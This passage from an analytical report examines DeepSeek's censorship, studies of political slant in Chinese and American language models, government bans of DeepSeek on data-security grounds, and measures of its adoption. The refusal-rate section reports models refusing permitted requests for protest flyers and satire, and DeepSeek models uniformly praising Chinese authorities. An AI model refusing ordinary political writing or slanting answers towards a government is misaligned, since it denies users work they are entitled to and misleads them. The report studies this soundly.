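Most of the audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author of the paper, later repeated the main tests on newer ones. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and this kind of slant was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, but they had memorised more ordinary web text too.

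The original paper compared DeepSeek's R1 directly with GPT-4o. As judged by GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99 per cent of the prompts in both English and Chinese. R1's answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o's were more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. In Messing's ranking of nine newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

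The 99 per cent figure measures how often R1's answers leaned further towards Beijing, not how much further. An answer slightly more favourable to Beijing counts the same as one that is far more favourable. CAISI's scores suggest the gap can be small in English, where DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated only a few more official talking points than American models did.

This gap is more likely to come from DeepSeek's later training, and from Chinese rules that make developers filter out politically unacceptable text, than from state media on the web, which GPT-4o was also trained on. A larger share of Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data may also contribute, though Pan and Xu found that refusals depended more on a model's country of origin than on the language of the question.

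DeepSeek's disadvantage therefore depends on the language the customer uses. A German company that works in English can avoid most of the slant by choosing an American model. A Singaporean newspaper that works in Chinese would gain less from switching, because American models also become more favourable to Beijing in that language.

### Requests to criticise governments

American models also refuse some requests to criticise the Chinese government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, and Meta finances it through a trust. One of the models was Meta's, but the company had no role in the research.

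In March 2026 the researchers asked each model, in English, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or wrote a flyer or limerick that contained no criticism.

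On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the freer ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 1% | 30% |
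| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (US) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (US) | 0% | 0% |

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of these differences. National laws don't fully explain them, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech. Anthropic's models contributed most to Taiwan's high rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5 per cent of requests about authorities in the other freer countries.

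The overall estimate is also imprecise because the test covered only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, but the data are consistent with any figure from about 3 to 27.

### DeepSeek's result in the same test

DeepSeek's refusal rates were unremarkable. R1's rate of 30 per cent matched those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and was about half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The China Media Project had described this version of R1 as DeepSeek's most tightly controlled up to then. The researchers accessed both DeepSeek models through Google's cloud with the content filters off, so the results reflect the models' weights more than the behaviour of DeepSeek's own app.

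An average refusal rate over five countries can hide a strong bias about one of them. R1's average would be 30 per cent if it refused 30 per cent of requests about each country, or if it refused every request about China and one in eight requests about each of the other four.

DeepSeek's models stood out when the researchers asked for opinions on whether an authority had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. V3.2 gave 60 clear answers about China's authorities, all in their favour. Of R1's 56 answers, 84 per cent favoured the authorities. The figure was 2 per cent for Grok 4 Fast and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no other model that gave at least 30 answers exceeded 43 per cent.

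The results call for some caution because advice against protesting counted as favourable to the government, even when it reflected concern for the user's safety. In restrictive countries, 57 per cent of the answers advising against protests came with reasoning that mentioned risk. Safety concerns cannot explain V3.2's result, since that model also approved of the Chinese authorities' performance and recommended supporting them every time. DeepSeek did not favour every restrictive government, as R1 answered favourably about Turkey's authorities only 2 per cent of the time.

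The Board's separate figures for Taiwan need correcting. As printed, they do not match the overall rates for the DeepSeek and Gemini models, but they match exactly if the two companies' rows are swapped. With the rows swapped, V3.2 refused 25 per cent of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with about 3 per cent for the other freer countries. Beijing would probably not object to a limerick mocking Taiwan's president, so the mention of Taiwan itself may have caused these refusals.

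### Whether American restrictions are equivalent

Many people who like DeepSeek say that American models are censored too. ChinaFile describes Reddit users complaining that OpenAI's chatbots would not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise plots that mention suicide. It also notes that the social network X suspended its owner's chatbot, Grok, after it generated text accusing the United States and Israel of genocide in Gaza.

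Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago who studies free expression, told ChinaFile that equating American and Chinese restrictions is a "false equivalence". She argues that American restrictions are mostly meant for safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, while China's come from the state and nobody can appeal against them.

The users have a point about the number of refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise restrictive governments far more often than either DeepSeek model. Claude and Llama 4 Maverick both refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and Gemini 3 Pro refused three. A protester in Brisbane who wants such a flyer is no better off if the model that refuses is American. The complaints about song lyrics are weaker, because a copyright rule does not protect a government from criticism.

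The difference in which governments benefit supports Yaqiu Wang's argument. Those three American models produced every anti-Trump flyer the researchers requested. Their refusals did not protect the US government, and some protected Beijing. DeepSeek's models consistently favoured the Chinese government, which regulates the company. GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States than R1 was, so American models may have some home bias too, but none of these tests found anything close to V3.2's unanimous approval of the Chinese authorities.

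Her point about intent is harder to test, because a refusal does not reveal why a company trained its model to refuse. For China, the evidence of intent comes from the Interim Measures. "Safety" only partly explains the refusals of American companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers about Turkey's president, once saying that it could not target world leaders "regardless of country", yet it wrote flyers about Trump and King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick told a user in Australia that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China.

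Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, as the Oversight Board stresses, so these replies don't prove that Anthropic or Meta decided to apply foreign laws. Osmonbekov also points out that neither the Board's study nor the Nature paper shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

Public pressure has sometimes changed American products. Google suspended Gemini's image generation of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures, and xAI acknowledged that a change to its software had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. But users need information to challenge a restriction, and the Board found it unclear how AI companies handle government demands. It urged the companies to disclose these demands and tell users when one affects an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond when Fortune asked about the findings, and Meta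 declined to comment.

The US Federal Trade Commission is also concerned that AI companies may distort answers to serve hidden ideological aims, according to *Chilling Political Dissent*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute considers this concern speculative and takes the Board's findings more seriously. The commission's concern is still very different from China's political review of models before launch.

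Unlike users of closed American models, DeepSeek's users can try to remove its censorship by downloading the weights and retraining them, as Perplexity and CTGT did with varying success. Customers who dislike Claude's refusals can instead switch to another American model, such as Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer and limerick requested in the Board's test.

Yaqiu Wang also argues that political censorship distorts what a model learns and inevitably makes it less reliable on other subjects. "Inevitably" is too strong, because CrowdStrike's results on code are statistically weak and Naseh and colleagues found little general harm in their Taiwan experiment.

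## Why governments and users distrust DeepSeek

People may distrust DeepSeek because they suspect that its answers are false or one-sided, that the company will not keep their data safe, or that the Chinese state directs the company. Evidence for one suspicion is not evidence for the others. For example, a privately hosted copy of R1 sends nothing to China but still describes Taiwan as Chinese.

According to IANS, the East Asia Forum article lists bans in Australia, Taiwan and Italy alongside its argument about censorship, which suggests that censorship caused the bans. Official documents mostly give other reasons, and the claim about Italy is wrong.

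### Australia, Taiwan and Italy

On 4 February 2025, Stephanie Foster, secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal agencies to block DeepSeek's products, apps and web services and to remove any they found on government systems and devices. The department's list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, still included the order in August 2026.

Foster's reason was an "unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The South Australian Government, which issued a matching ruling, describes the risk as extensive data collection combined with a foreign government's power to demand the data outside normal legal process. Neither source gives censorship as a reason.

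According to *Open source and under control* (Yu, 2025), the Australian government said its ban had nothing to do with DeepSeek's country of origin. That is hard to believe when the stated risk includes orders from a foreign government. But the department has used the same kind of order against other foreign products, including TikTok in 2023 and those of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab later in February 2025. Kaspersky is best known for antivirus software, which doesn't answer political questions, so Australia evidently bars foreign technology even when censored answers aren't a concern.

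Taiwan's case fits the article better. Its digital ministry acted on 31 January 2025, and Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a full ban for government agencies on 3 February. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the ban was stricter than the previous week's wording that agencies "should not" use DeepSeek. The restrictions also cover public schools, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure. Universities may use DeepSeek with approval.

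The ministry's notice, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, gives data transfers abroad and possible leaks as the reasons. Premier Cho also mentioned possible copyright breaches, ideological censorship and bias in the training data (Taipei Times, 2025). Two days later President Lai Ching-te, speaking as chair of the Democratic Progressive Party, put censorship ahead of privacy in a list of concerns about DeepSeek. Taiwan has reason to care because DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's claim to the island.

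On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the personal data of anyone in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). The order was not limited to government systems, and it restricted the companies without placing any duty on Italian officials.

The Garante had questioned the companies two days earlier. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian stores, and were not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante rejected their argument because people in Italy could still use the website. It found that the privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and allowed storage in China without the safeguards the law requires. The order does not mention censorship.

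DeepSeek only partly complied with the Garante's order. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* found that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website still worked. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure* instead reports that DeepSeek restored the service only after making commitments on data protection. It is unclear whether the Garante has formally lifted the order.

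A separate Italian case concerned the accuracy of DeepSeek's answers. The competition authority, AGCM (2025), objected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough about "hallucinations", or false statements that a model invents. In December 2025 it accepted the company's promise to display permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and work on reducing hallucinations. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) calls the Italian version DeepSeek's first country-specific chatbot.

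The authority was concerned about invented information, which is a problem for every language model, rather than political slant. Its later statement, AGCM (2026), announces similar commitments from NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. DeepSeek promised, among other remedies, to prioritize "authoritative" sources. That may reduce invented court cases, but it could make answers about Chinese politics worse if the company treats state media as authoritative.

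### Measures in other countries

On 27 June 2025 Meike Kamp, data protection commissioner for the German state of Berlin, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, according to the press release *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). The GDPR lets a company send personal data outside the EU only if the data keeps an equivalent level of protection. Kamp had asked DeepSeek in May to meet that standard, stop the transfers or withdraw the app, but the company had not complied.

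Kamp's notice left the decision to Apple and Google. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises this use of a law on illegal online content because it makes app stores judge complex privacy disputes. It is unclear what the two companies decided.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 while the privacy regulator investigated its handling of user data. The regulator found that the company had sent user data to three firms in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). An official acknowledged in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek had neither told users nor asked their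 permission.

DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* marks the case as concluded in November 2025. The published findings concern personal data, so DeepSeek seems to have satisfied the regulator without changing its answers to political questions.

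The Czech Republic gave the most detailed reasons. On 9 July 2025, its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), which rates the threat as "high". The government barred DeepSeek's products from state administration the same day, according to KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025). NÚKIB also discusses censorship, including DeepSeek's refusal to describe the events at Tiananmen, but introduces this with "Beyond the justification for this warning".

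Canada and several US federal agencies have restricted DeepSeek on government devices, which ChinaFile attributes to worries about data security. Texas was early to do the same, citing security, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025), and NÚKIB also lists Virginia and New York as states with similar restrictions.

| Place | Measure | Main reasons given | Is censorship a stated reason? | Latest known status |
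|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ban on federal systems and devices, 4 February 2025 | Data collection; foreign government's access | No | In force, August 2026 |
| Taiwan | Ban for public bodies, 31 January 2025, tightened 3 February | Data transfers; leaks; information security | Yes, in the premier's statement but not the ministry's notice | In force, June 2026 |
| Italy | Order to stop processing data of people in Italy, 30 January 2025 | Breaches of EU privacy law | No | Order's status unclear; chatbot carried Italian warnings by April 2026 |
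| Germany | Berlin regulator's notice to Apple and Google, 27 June 2025 | Unlawful data transfers to China | No | Outcome unclear |
| South Korea | Privacy investigation and suspension of new downloads, February 2025 | Transfers without notice or consent | No | Downloads resumed April 2025; case concluded November 2025 |
| Czech Republic | Security warning and ban in state administration, 9 July 2025 | Data; weak security; Chinese law | No, though the warning discusses it | Unclear after July 2025 |
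| Canada | Restriction on government devices, by April 2025 | Data security | None reported | Unclear |
| United States | Bans by several federal agencies and some states, from early 2025 | Data security | None reported | Varies; no complete count |

All eight cite data or security, and only Taiwan also cites censorship. The rows for Canada and the United States rely on summaries by ChinaFile and NÚKIB, so this count could miss an individual order that mentions censorship. The eight judgements are also not all independent; South Australia's ruling, for example, adopts the federal government's assessment.

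### Whether censorship was an unstated reason

Officials can cite only the reasons their legal powers allow. The Garante enforces privacy law, so it could not have fined DeepSeek for saying that Taiwan is part of China. Politicians can give their reasons more freely, as Taiwan's did. Counting legal reasons may therefore understate how much censorship worried the people who made these decisions.

The exemptions are better evidence of what governments wanted to prevent. NÚKIB's warning does not apply to DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers. South Australia also exempts locally run open models, and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* does so if the "entire codebase" is open to inspection. Taiwan's science minister advised universities to download the model onto computers that held no personal data.

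The full R1 keeps its political restrictions when run locally, so a government concerned mainly about slanted answers would have little reason to exempt local copies. The exemptions may partly reflect a mistaken belief that local copies are uncensored, though nothing in NÚKIB's notice suggests this.

Censorship could still matter indirectly, as a visible sign of state control. NÚKIB argues that DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan show that the Chinese government influences the company. An official who sees that DeepSeek censors its chatbot's answers about history to suit Beijing may reasonably wonder whether the company would also hand over user data on request. This is the best version of the article's argument about governments. But NÚKIB had ample other evidence for its conclusion, and it has also warned about TikTok and the telecoms equipment maker Huawei.

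### What DeepSeek does with data

DeepSeek's privacy policy states that the company collects, processes and stores personal data in China. According to the Berlin commissioner, this includes everything users type, their chat histories and uploaded files, and information about their location, devices and networks. NÚKIB says that DeepSeek does not specify how long it keeps the data or whether it ever deletes it. The December 2024 policy also mentioned recording the pattern and rhythm of users' keystrokes, but the February 2025 version did not.

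DeepSeek sent some of the data to other companies. In South Korea the recipients included Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud platform linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. CADE's *Privacy violations* reports that DeepSeek stopped sending users' prompts to the platform on 10 April 2025 and that the regulator recommended destroying those already sent.

NÚKIB also found ordinary security failings. The iPhone app sent some device information without encryption because DeepSeek had switched off a protection built into Apple's system. The app also used an outdated encryption method and stored the keys in its code, where an attacker could find them. The Android app was open to an attack that shows users a fake login screen and steals their passwords. Days after R1's launch, security researchers found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that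 included chat histories and secret keys.

DeepSeek could fix most of these faults with better engineering, and some may already be fixed, but it would still be subject to Chinese law. NÚKIB cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. Another rule requires technology makers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and bars them from telling foreign organisations. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security.

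These sources show that user data reaches China and that the state can legally obtain it, but they do not document a case of Chinese intelligence using DeepSeek's data. NÚKIB considers such use "highly likely", based partly on China's past cyberattacks on the Czech foreign ministry and partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check. A government can justify a precaution without proof of misuse, but the lack of proof matters to anyone judging claims about the company.

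### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The US House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party gave all three reasons for distrust in a report called "DeepSeek Unmasked". According to ChinaFile's summary, the committee accused DeepSeek of stealing from American AI models, spreading Beijing's propaganda, and moving user data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

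The last accusation depends on work by the cybersecurity company Feroot Security, which found connections to China Mobile in DeepSeek's login page. China Mobile is a state-owned telecoms operator that the US Department of Defense has designated a Chinese military company. These connections are a reason to investigate what data passes through them, but they alone don't show that the Chinese military receives any. NÚKIB separately reports data transfers to China Mobile's servers, citing "available information".

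There is much better public evidence for the propaganda charge, because anyone can ask the model questions. The charge also shows that some American politicians object to DeepSeek's answers. But the committee exists to examine rivalry with China, and its report is not a ban, so it does not explain why agencies and states restricted the app.

### What the public thinks

Only surveys could support the claim that users worldwide distrust DeepSeek. To separate the effect of censorship from that of nationality, a survey could show everyone the same answers but tell some people that the model was Chinese and others that it was American. Half of each group would also learn that the model censored politics. This would be better than asking whether people "trust Chinese AI", because someone could answer no after reading about data leaks or because they dislike China.

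Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* explores why people trust one model over another. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025, including office workers, students and small business owners. The researchers recruited participants through community contacts and an open call online. Seventeen of the 20 strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek to American ones such as ChatGPT.

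Few users gave technical reasons. One said that a local model felt more trustworthy because "it's 'ours'", and a teacher compared choosing Doubao to supporting the home team. Others wanted their data to stay in China. An office worker said that a Chinese citizen could seek legal help if their data leaked in China, but would not know whom to call if it reached the United States. European regulators have the same worry about DeepSeek users whose data goes to China.

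The researchers distinguish "procedural trust", which concerns how a system handles data, from "epistemic trust", which concerns whether its answers are candid and complete. Some interviewees had procedural trust in DeepSeek but epistemic trust in ChatGPT. When a lawyer asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings, Chinese models gave only "template-like" replies, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms, so the lawyer found ChatGPT more trustworthy. A graduate student preferred DeepSeek because it kept data in China, but used ChatGPT to complain about the university so that the Chinese authorities would not find out.

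These users had noticed the censorship but kept using Chinese models, switching only for sensitive subjects. If people elsewhere behave the same way, DeepSeek would lose some conversations to censorship but keep its customers. But foreigners can switch to an American model more easily, and they don't have the same patriotic reason to stay or the same fear of local surveillance.

The study is also far too small to measure opinion, even in Shanghai. The 20 participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a result of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. Qu and Wang call their findings preliminary.

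Evidence from outside China is mostly anecdotal. ChinaFile quotes Reddit users who do not care about DeepSeek's answers on Tiananmen or Taiwan as long as it is good and cheap, but people who join a forum about DeepSeek are likely to be fans. ChinaFile also cites 2023 Pew research showing that Chinese technology impressed people around the world, but that research predates R1, and people can admire a country's technology without trusting it with their data. Neither source shows how trust in DeepSeek varies between countries or how it changes when people learn about the censorship.

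Some people may trust these models too much. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers who compared R1's reasoning with its answers, told ChinaFile that people treat language models as authorities without understanding that some were trained on state propaganda. The warning suggests that censorship has not already driven these people away.

### What businesses say

The few published comments on businesses' reasons suggest that censorship matters little to them. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that censorship "does not appear to be a primary concern" for many Western users in research and business. Companies mostly want a model to answer questions such as where a customer's order is. This is an informed impression, since Franzen follows the industry but does not buy models for a large company.

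Ramp, an American financial services firm, can see what its business customers pay for. Its economist Ara Kharazian told ChinaFile that some had experimented with DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suggests an alternative to the article's explanation, because customers who switch for better value would do so even if DeepSeek were uncensored. However, payment records do not show why customers switched, and they omit any company whose lawyers ruled out DeepSeek before anyone tried it.

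NÚKIB writes that private companies and academic institutions around the world have banned DeepSeek's products, partly because of security and data protection risks, but it doesn't name them or say how many there are. Using DeepSeek's models through an American host can ease the concern about data protection. A spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' prompts or the models' replies with the companies that make the models.

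None of these sources is a representative survey of buyers. In a useful one, companies that had rejected DeepSeek would rank their reasons, with censorship, data protection, legal risk, price and quality as separate options. It would also need to include companies that use a Chinese model without knowing it, since they may distrust DeepSeek and still use it. NÚKIB warns that customers may not realise that another company's app relies on DeepSeek's API, and CEPA, a think tank in Washington, makes a similar point about products built on Chinese open models.

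## How widely DeepSeek and other Chinese models are used

The East Asia Forum article is right that DeepSeek's app has lost its early momentum and that most consumers outside China use American chatbots. But developers use Chinese models heavily. They download new Chinese open-weight models slightly more often than American ones, and Chinese models handle about half the traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Promptfoo and CEIAS used for their tests. American companies still appear to receive most business spending on AI models.

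### What each measure counts

Each measure of adoption covers only some kinds of use. Suppose a company downloads a DeepSeek model once, runs it on its own servers and builds a customer service tool with 200,000 users. This adds one download on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but nothing to DeepSeek's app downloads, active users or revenue. A student who installs the app, asks one question and deletes it adds one app download and one active user.

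| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App downloads | New installations from app stores | Whether people keep using the app; use through a website; often, Chinese Android stores |
| Active users | People who open an app in a given period | How much they use it; use through other companies' products |
| Open-weight downloads | Copies of a model fetched from a sharing site | What happens after the download; all use of hosted services |
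| Marketplace traffic | Text that passes through one marketplace, such as OpenRouter | Direct contracts, the big cloud platforms, private copies and apps |
| Business spending | Money that companies pay to suppliers | Free use, including most private copies of open-weight models |

Website visits reflect use that a count of app downloads would miss. Panto AI reports 350.8 million visits to DeepSeek's site in March 2026, but one person can make many visits, so this isn't the number of users. Conversable Economist (2026) describes a RAND Corporation study that tracked visits from 135 countries to 20 American and Chinese chatbot sites. The researchers acknowledge that web traffic doesn't capture organisations that download an open model and run it themselves.

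### The fall in app downloads

The article's estimates of 171 million downloads in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026, as IANS reports them, suggest a fall of 80 per cent, but the second figure covers only six months. Doubling it gives 70 million for a full year, and a smaller fall:

(171 − 70) ÷ 171 = 0.59, or 59 per cent

Doubling is still a crude correction, because R1's release in January 2025 caused a surge in downloads. Click Vision reproduces quarterly estimates from the data site Business of Apps: 83 million downloads in the first quarter of 2025, 39 million in the second, 20 million in the third, 18 million in the fourth, and 13 million in the first quarter of 2026. By these estimates, more than half of the 2025 downloads came in the first quarter.

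If the article's 171 million downloads followed the same pattern, about 130 million came in the first half of 2025 and 41 million in the second. The 35 million for the first half of 2026 would then be 73 per cent below the first half of 2025, but only about 14 per cent below the second half. Most of the fall had happened by the summer of 2025.

Downloads may even have risen in spring 2026. Subtracting the 13 million downloads in the first quarter from the article's 35 million leaves 22 million for the second quarter, when DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The two figures come from different sources that may count downloads differently, so this is only weak evidence of a recovery.

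It is unclear which firm produced the article's figures or which stores and countries they cover. The Business of Apps estimates for 2025 add up to 160 million, which is close to but not the same as the article's total, so the two totals may come from different trackers or different versions of one estimate.

Trackers can disagree by much more than that. Backlinko reports 57.2 million downloads from Apple's App Store and Google Play by 22 May 2025, while Business of Apps reports 83 million for the first quarter alone. Coverage of China may explain some of the gap. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, where Android users get apps from stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and others, so a count of only Apple's and Google's stores leaves out most Chinese phones.

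It matters whether the article's figures include China, because the article uses the fall as evidence about consumers outside China. According to Backlinko, about 31 per cent of DeepSeek's monthly users in January 2025 were in China, 14 per cent in India and 7 per cent in Indonesia. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek sees sharp decline in chatbot downloads* (2025) describes a significant drop in China in the second quarter of 2025, as consumers there turned to apps for office work and study. If the article's figures include China, they combine this drop with any loss of interest abroad.

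DeepSeek was the third most downloaded AI app of 2025, after ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to a ranking by the research firm Sensor Tower reported by 9to5Mac. But it has done worse than the chatbot market as a whole. Apptopia (2026), another tracker, found that worldwide downloads of the most popular chatbot apps were about 2 per cent lower in July 2026 than in July 2025. This was the first such decline, and it is too small to explain DeepSeek's fall of more than half.

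### How many people still use the app

DeepSeek's Chinese audience seems to have held steady in early 2026 while downloads fell, which can happen because people who already have the app do not need to install it again. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, cite estimates by the tracker Xsignal that DeepSeek had 139 million monthly users in July. That was 15.9 per cent fewer than in June, which implies a June total of about 165 million. The July drop was the largest of the year, but it only returned DeepSeek to its January level.

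DeepSeek was the third most used AI app in China in May, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by TechNode (2026). It had 130 million monthly users, compared with 382 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen. About 499 million people used at least one dedicated AI app, so roughly a quarter of them used DeepSeek. These estimates are uncertain too. Xsignal has put Doubao above 500 million users for five months in a row, including May.

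American apps dominate the global market for AI assistants. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May 2026, which give ChatGPT 46.4 per cent of the market, Gemini 27.7 per cent, Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent and DeepSeek less than 5 per cent. The three American apps' combined share of about 84 per cent supports the East Asia Forum report's claim that consumers outside China "reach overwhelmingly for US models".

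However, Sensor Tower probably understates DeepSeek's worldwide use. It estimates that Claude had 245 million monthly users. If that is 10.3 per cent of the market, the total is about 2.4 billion, and DeepSeek's share of less than 5 per cent is fewer than about 120 million users. QuestMobile counted 130 million DeepSeek users in China alone in the same month. Sensor Tower has probably missed many Chinese users, so its shares describe the market outside China better than the worldwide market.

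### Where people use DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share by country for the second half of 2025. The company used anonymised data from its own products and adjusted them for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems.

DeepSeek's share was highest in China, at 89 per cent, followed by Belarus at 56 per cent, Cuba at 49 per cent and Russia at 43 per cent. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds about 25 per cent for Iran and 23 per cent for Syria. In many of these places, American AI services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. DeepSeek's share remained low in North America and Europe, and it had very few users in Israel and South Korea, where other chatbots were well established.

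Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its share was between 11 and 14 per cent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. DeepSeek has a real presence in those four countries, but most AI users there appear to have chosen something else.

A large market share can also mean few users. If 10 per cent of a country's adults use AI and 14 per cent of those use DeepSeek, only 1.4 per cent of adults use DeepSeek. ClickOrlando reports that overall AI use was low in both Belarus and Cuba, so DeepSeek's lead there adds few users to its worldwide total.

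The estimate of an 89 per cent share in China is hard to believe. Even allowing for the several months between the two counts, it does not fit QuestMobile's later figures, in which Doubao had almost three times as many users as DeepSeek. Microsoft may have little data on what people do on Chinese phones, or it may not have counted Doubao among DeepSeek's rivals. Either problem would affect the other countries less, because Doubao is mainly a Chinese product, but the Chinese result is a reason to treat all the shares as rough.

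Microsoft also has competing interests in DeepSeek. It sells AI products that compete with DeepSeek's app and bans its own employees from using DeepSeek, but its cloud business offers R1 to customers. The report presents DeepSeek's growth in Africa as part of a contest between the United States and China, a view that suits an American supplier seeking government support. But the finding doesn't flatter Microsoft, so the company is less likely to have deliberately exaggerated it.

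### Downloads of open-weight models

Chinese companies do much better among developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. For models created in the last year of that period, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent, more than half of the Chinese total, and its R1 was the most downloaded new model. Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6 per cent.

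The Chinese lead over the United States was small, and neither country had a majority. Models from people with no stated affiliation made up 33.8 per cent of downloads, and models from international or online groups made up 23.8 per cent. Many of these were compressed or adapted versions of Chinese or American models. Crediting each download to the original developer would change the national shares.

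Automatic downloads make such counts hard to interpret. Programmers often run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and each test may download a model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. A company's servers may also download the same model each time they restart.

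Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day, leaving out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. A test system that downloads a new model 50 times a day for a year would add 18,250 to the raw count, but only 365 under the daily limit. Even 365 is far too high if nobody reads the model's answers, and the Nairobi company with 200,000 users still counts as one download.

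Different counting rules can give very different results. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* draws on the same study but reports that China had 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models and the United States 27.9 per cent. It also attributes 2.7 billion downloads to China. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for all countries over five years, so the larger figure cannot come from their cleaned data. It probably comes from the study's online dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's less precise public counts. China leads under both sets of rules, by about one percentage point in the safer estimate and sixteen in the other.

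CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. The starting point was low because R1 appeared only in late January, and CAISI's announcement does not include the number of downloads.

NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 per cent as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5 per cent as many as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1. An American company that publishes a strong open model can therefore still attract more developers than DeepSeek did.

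Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face between 8 November and 8 December 2025 were Chinese, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong also found that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any Western family, including Meta's Llama.

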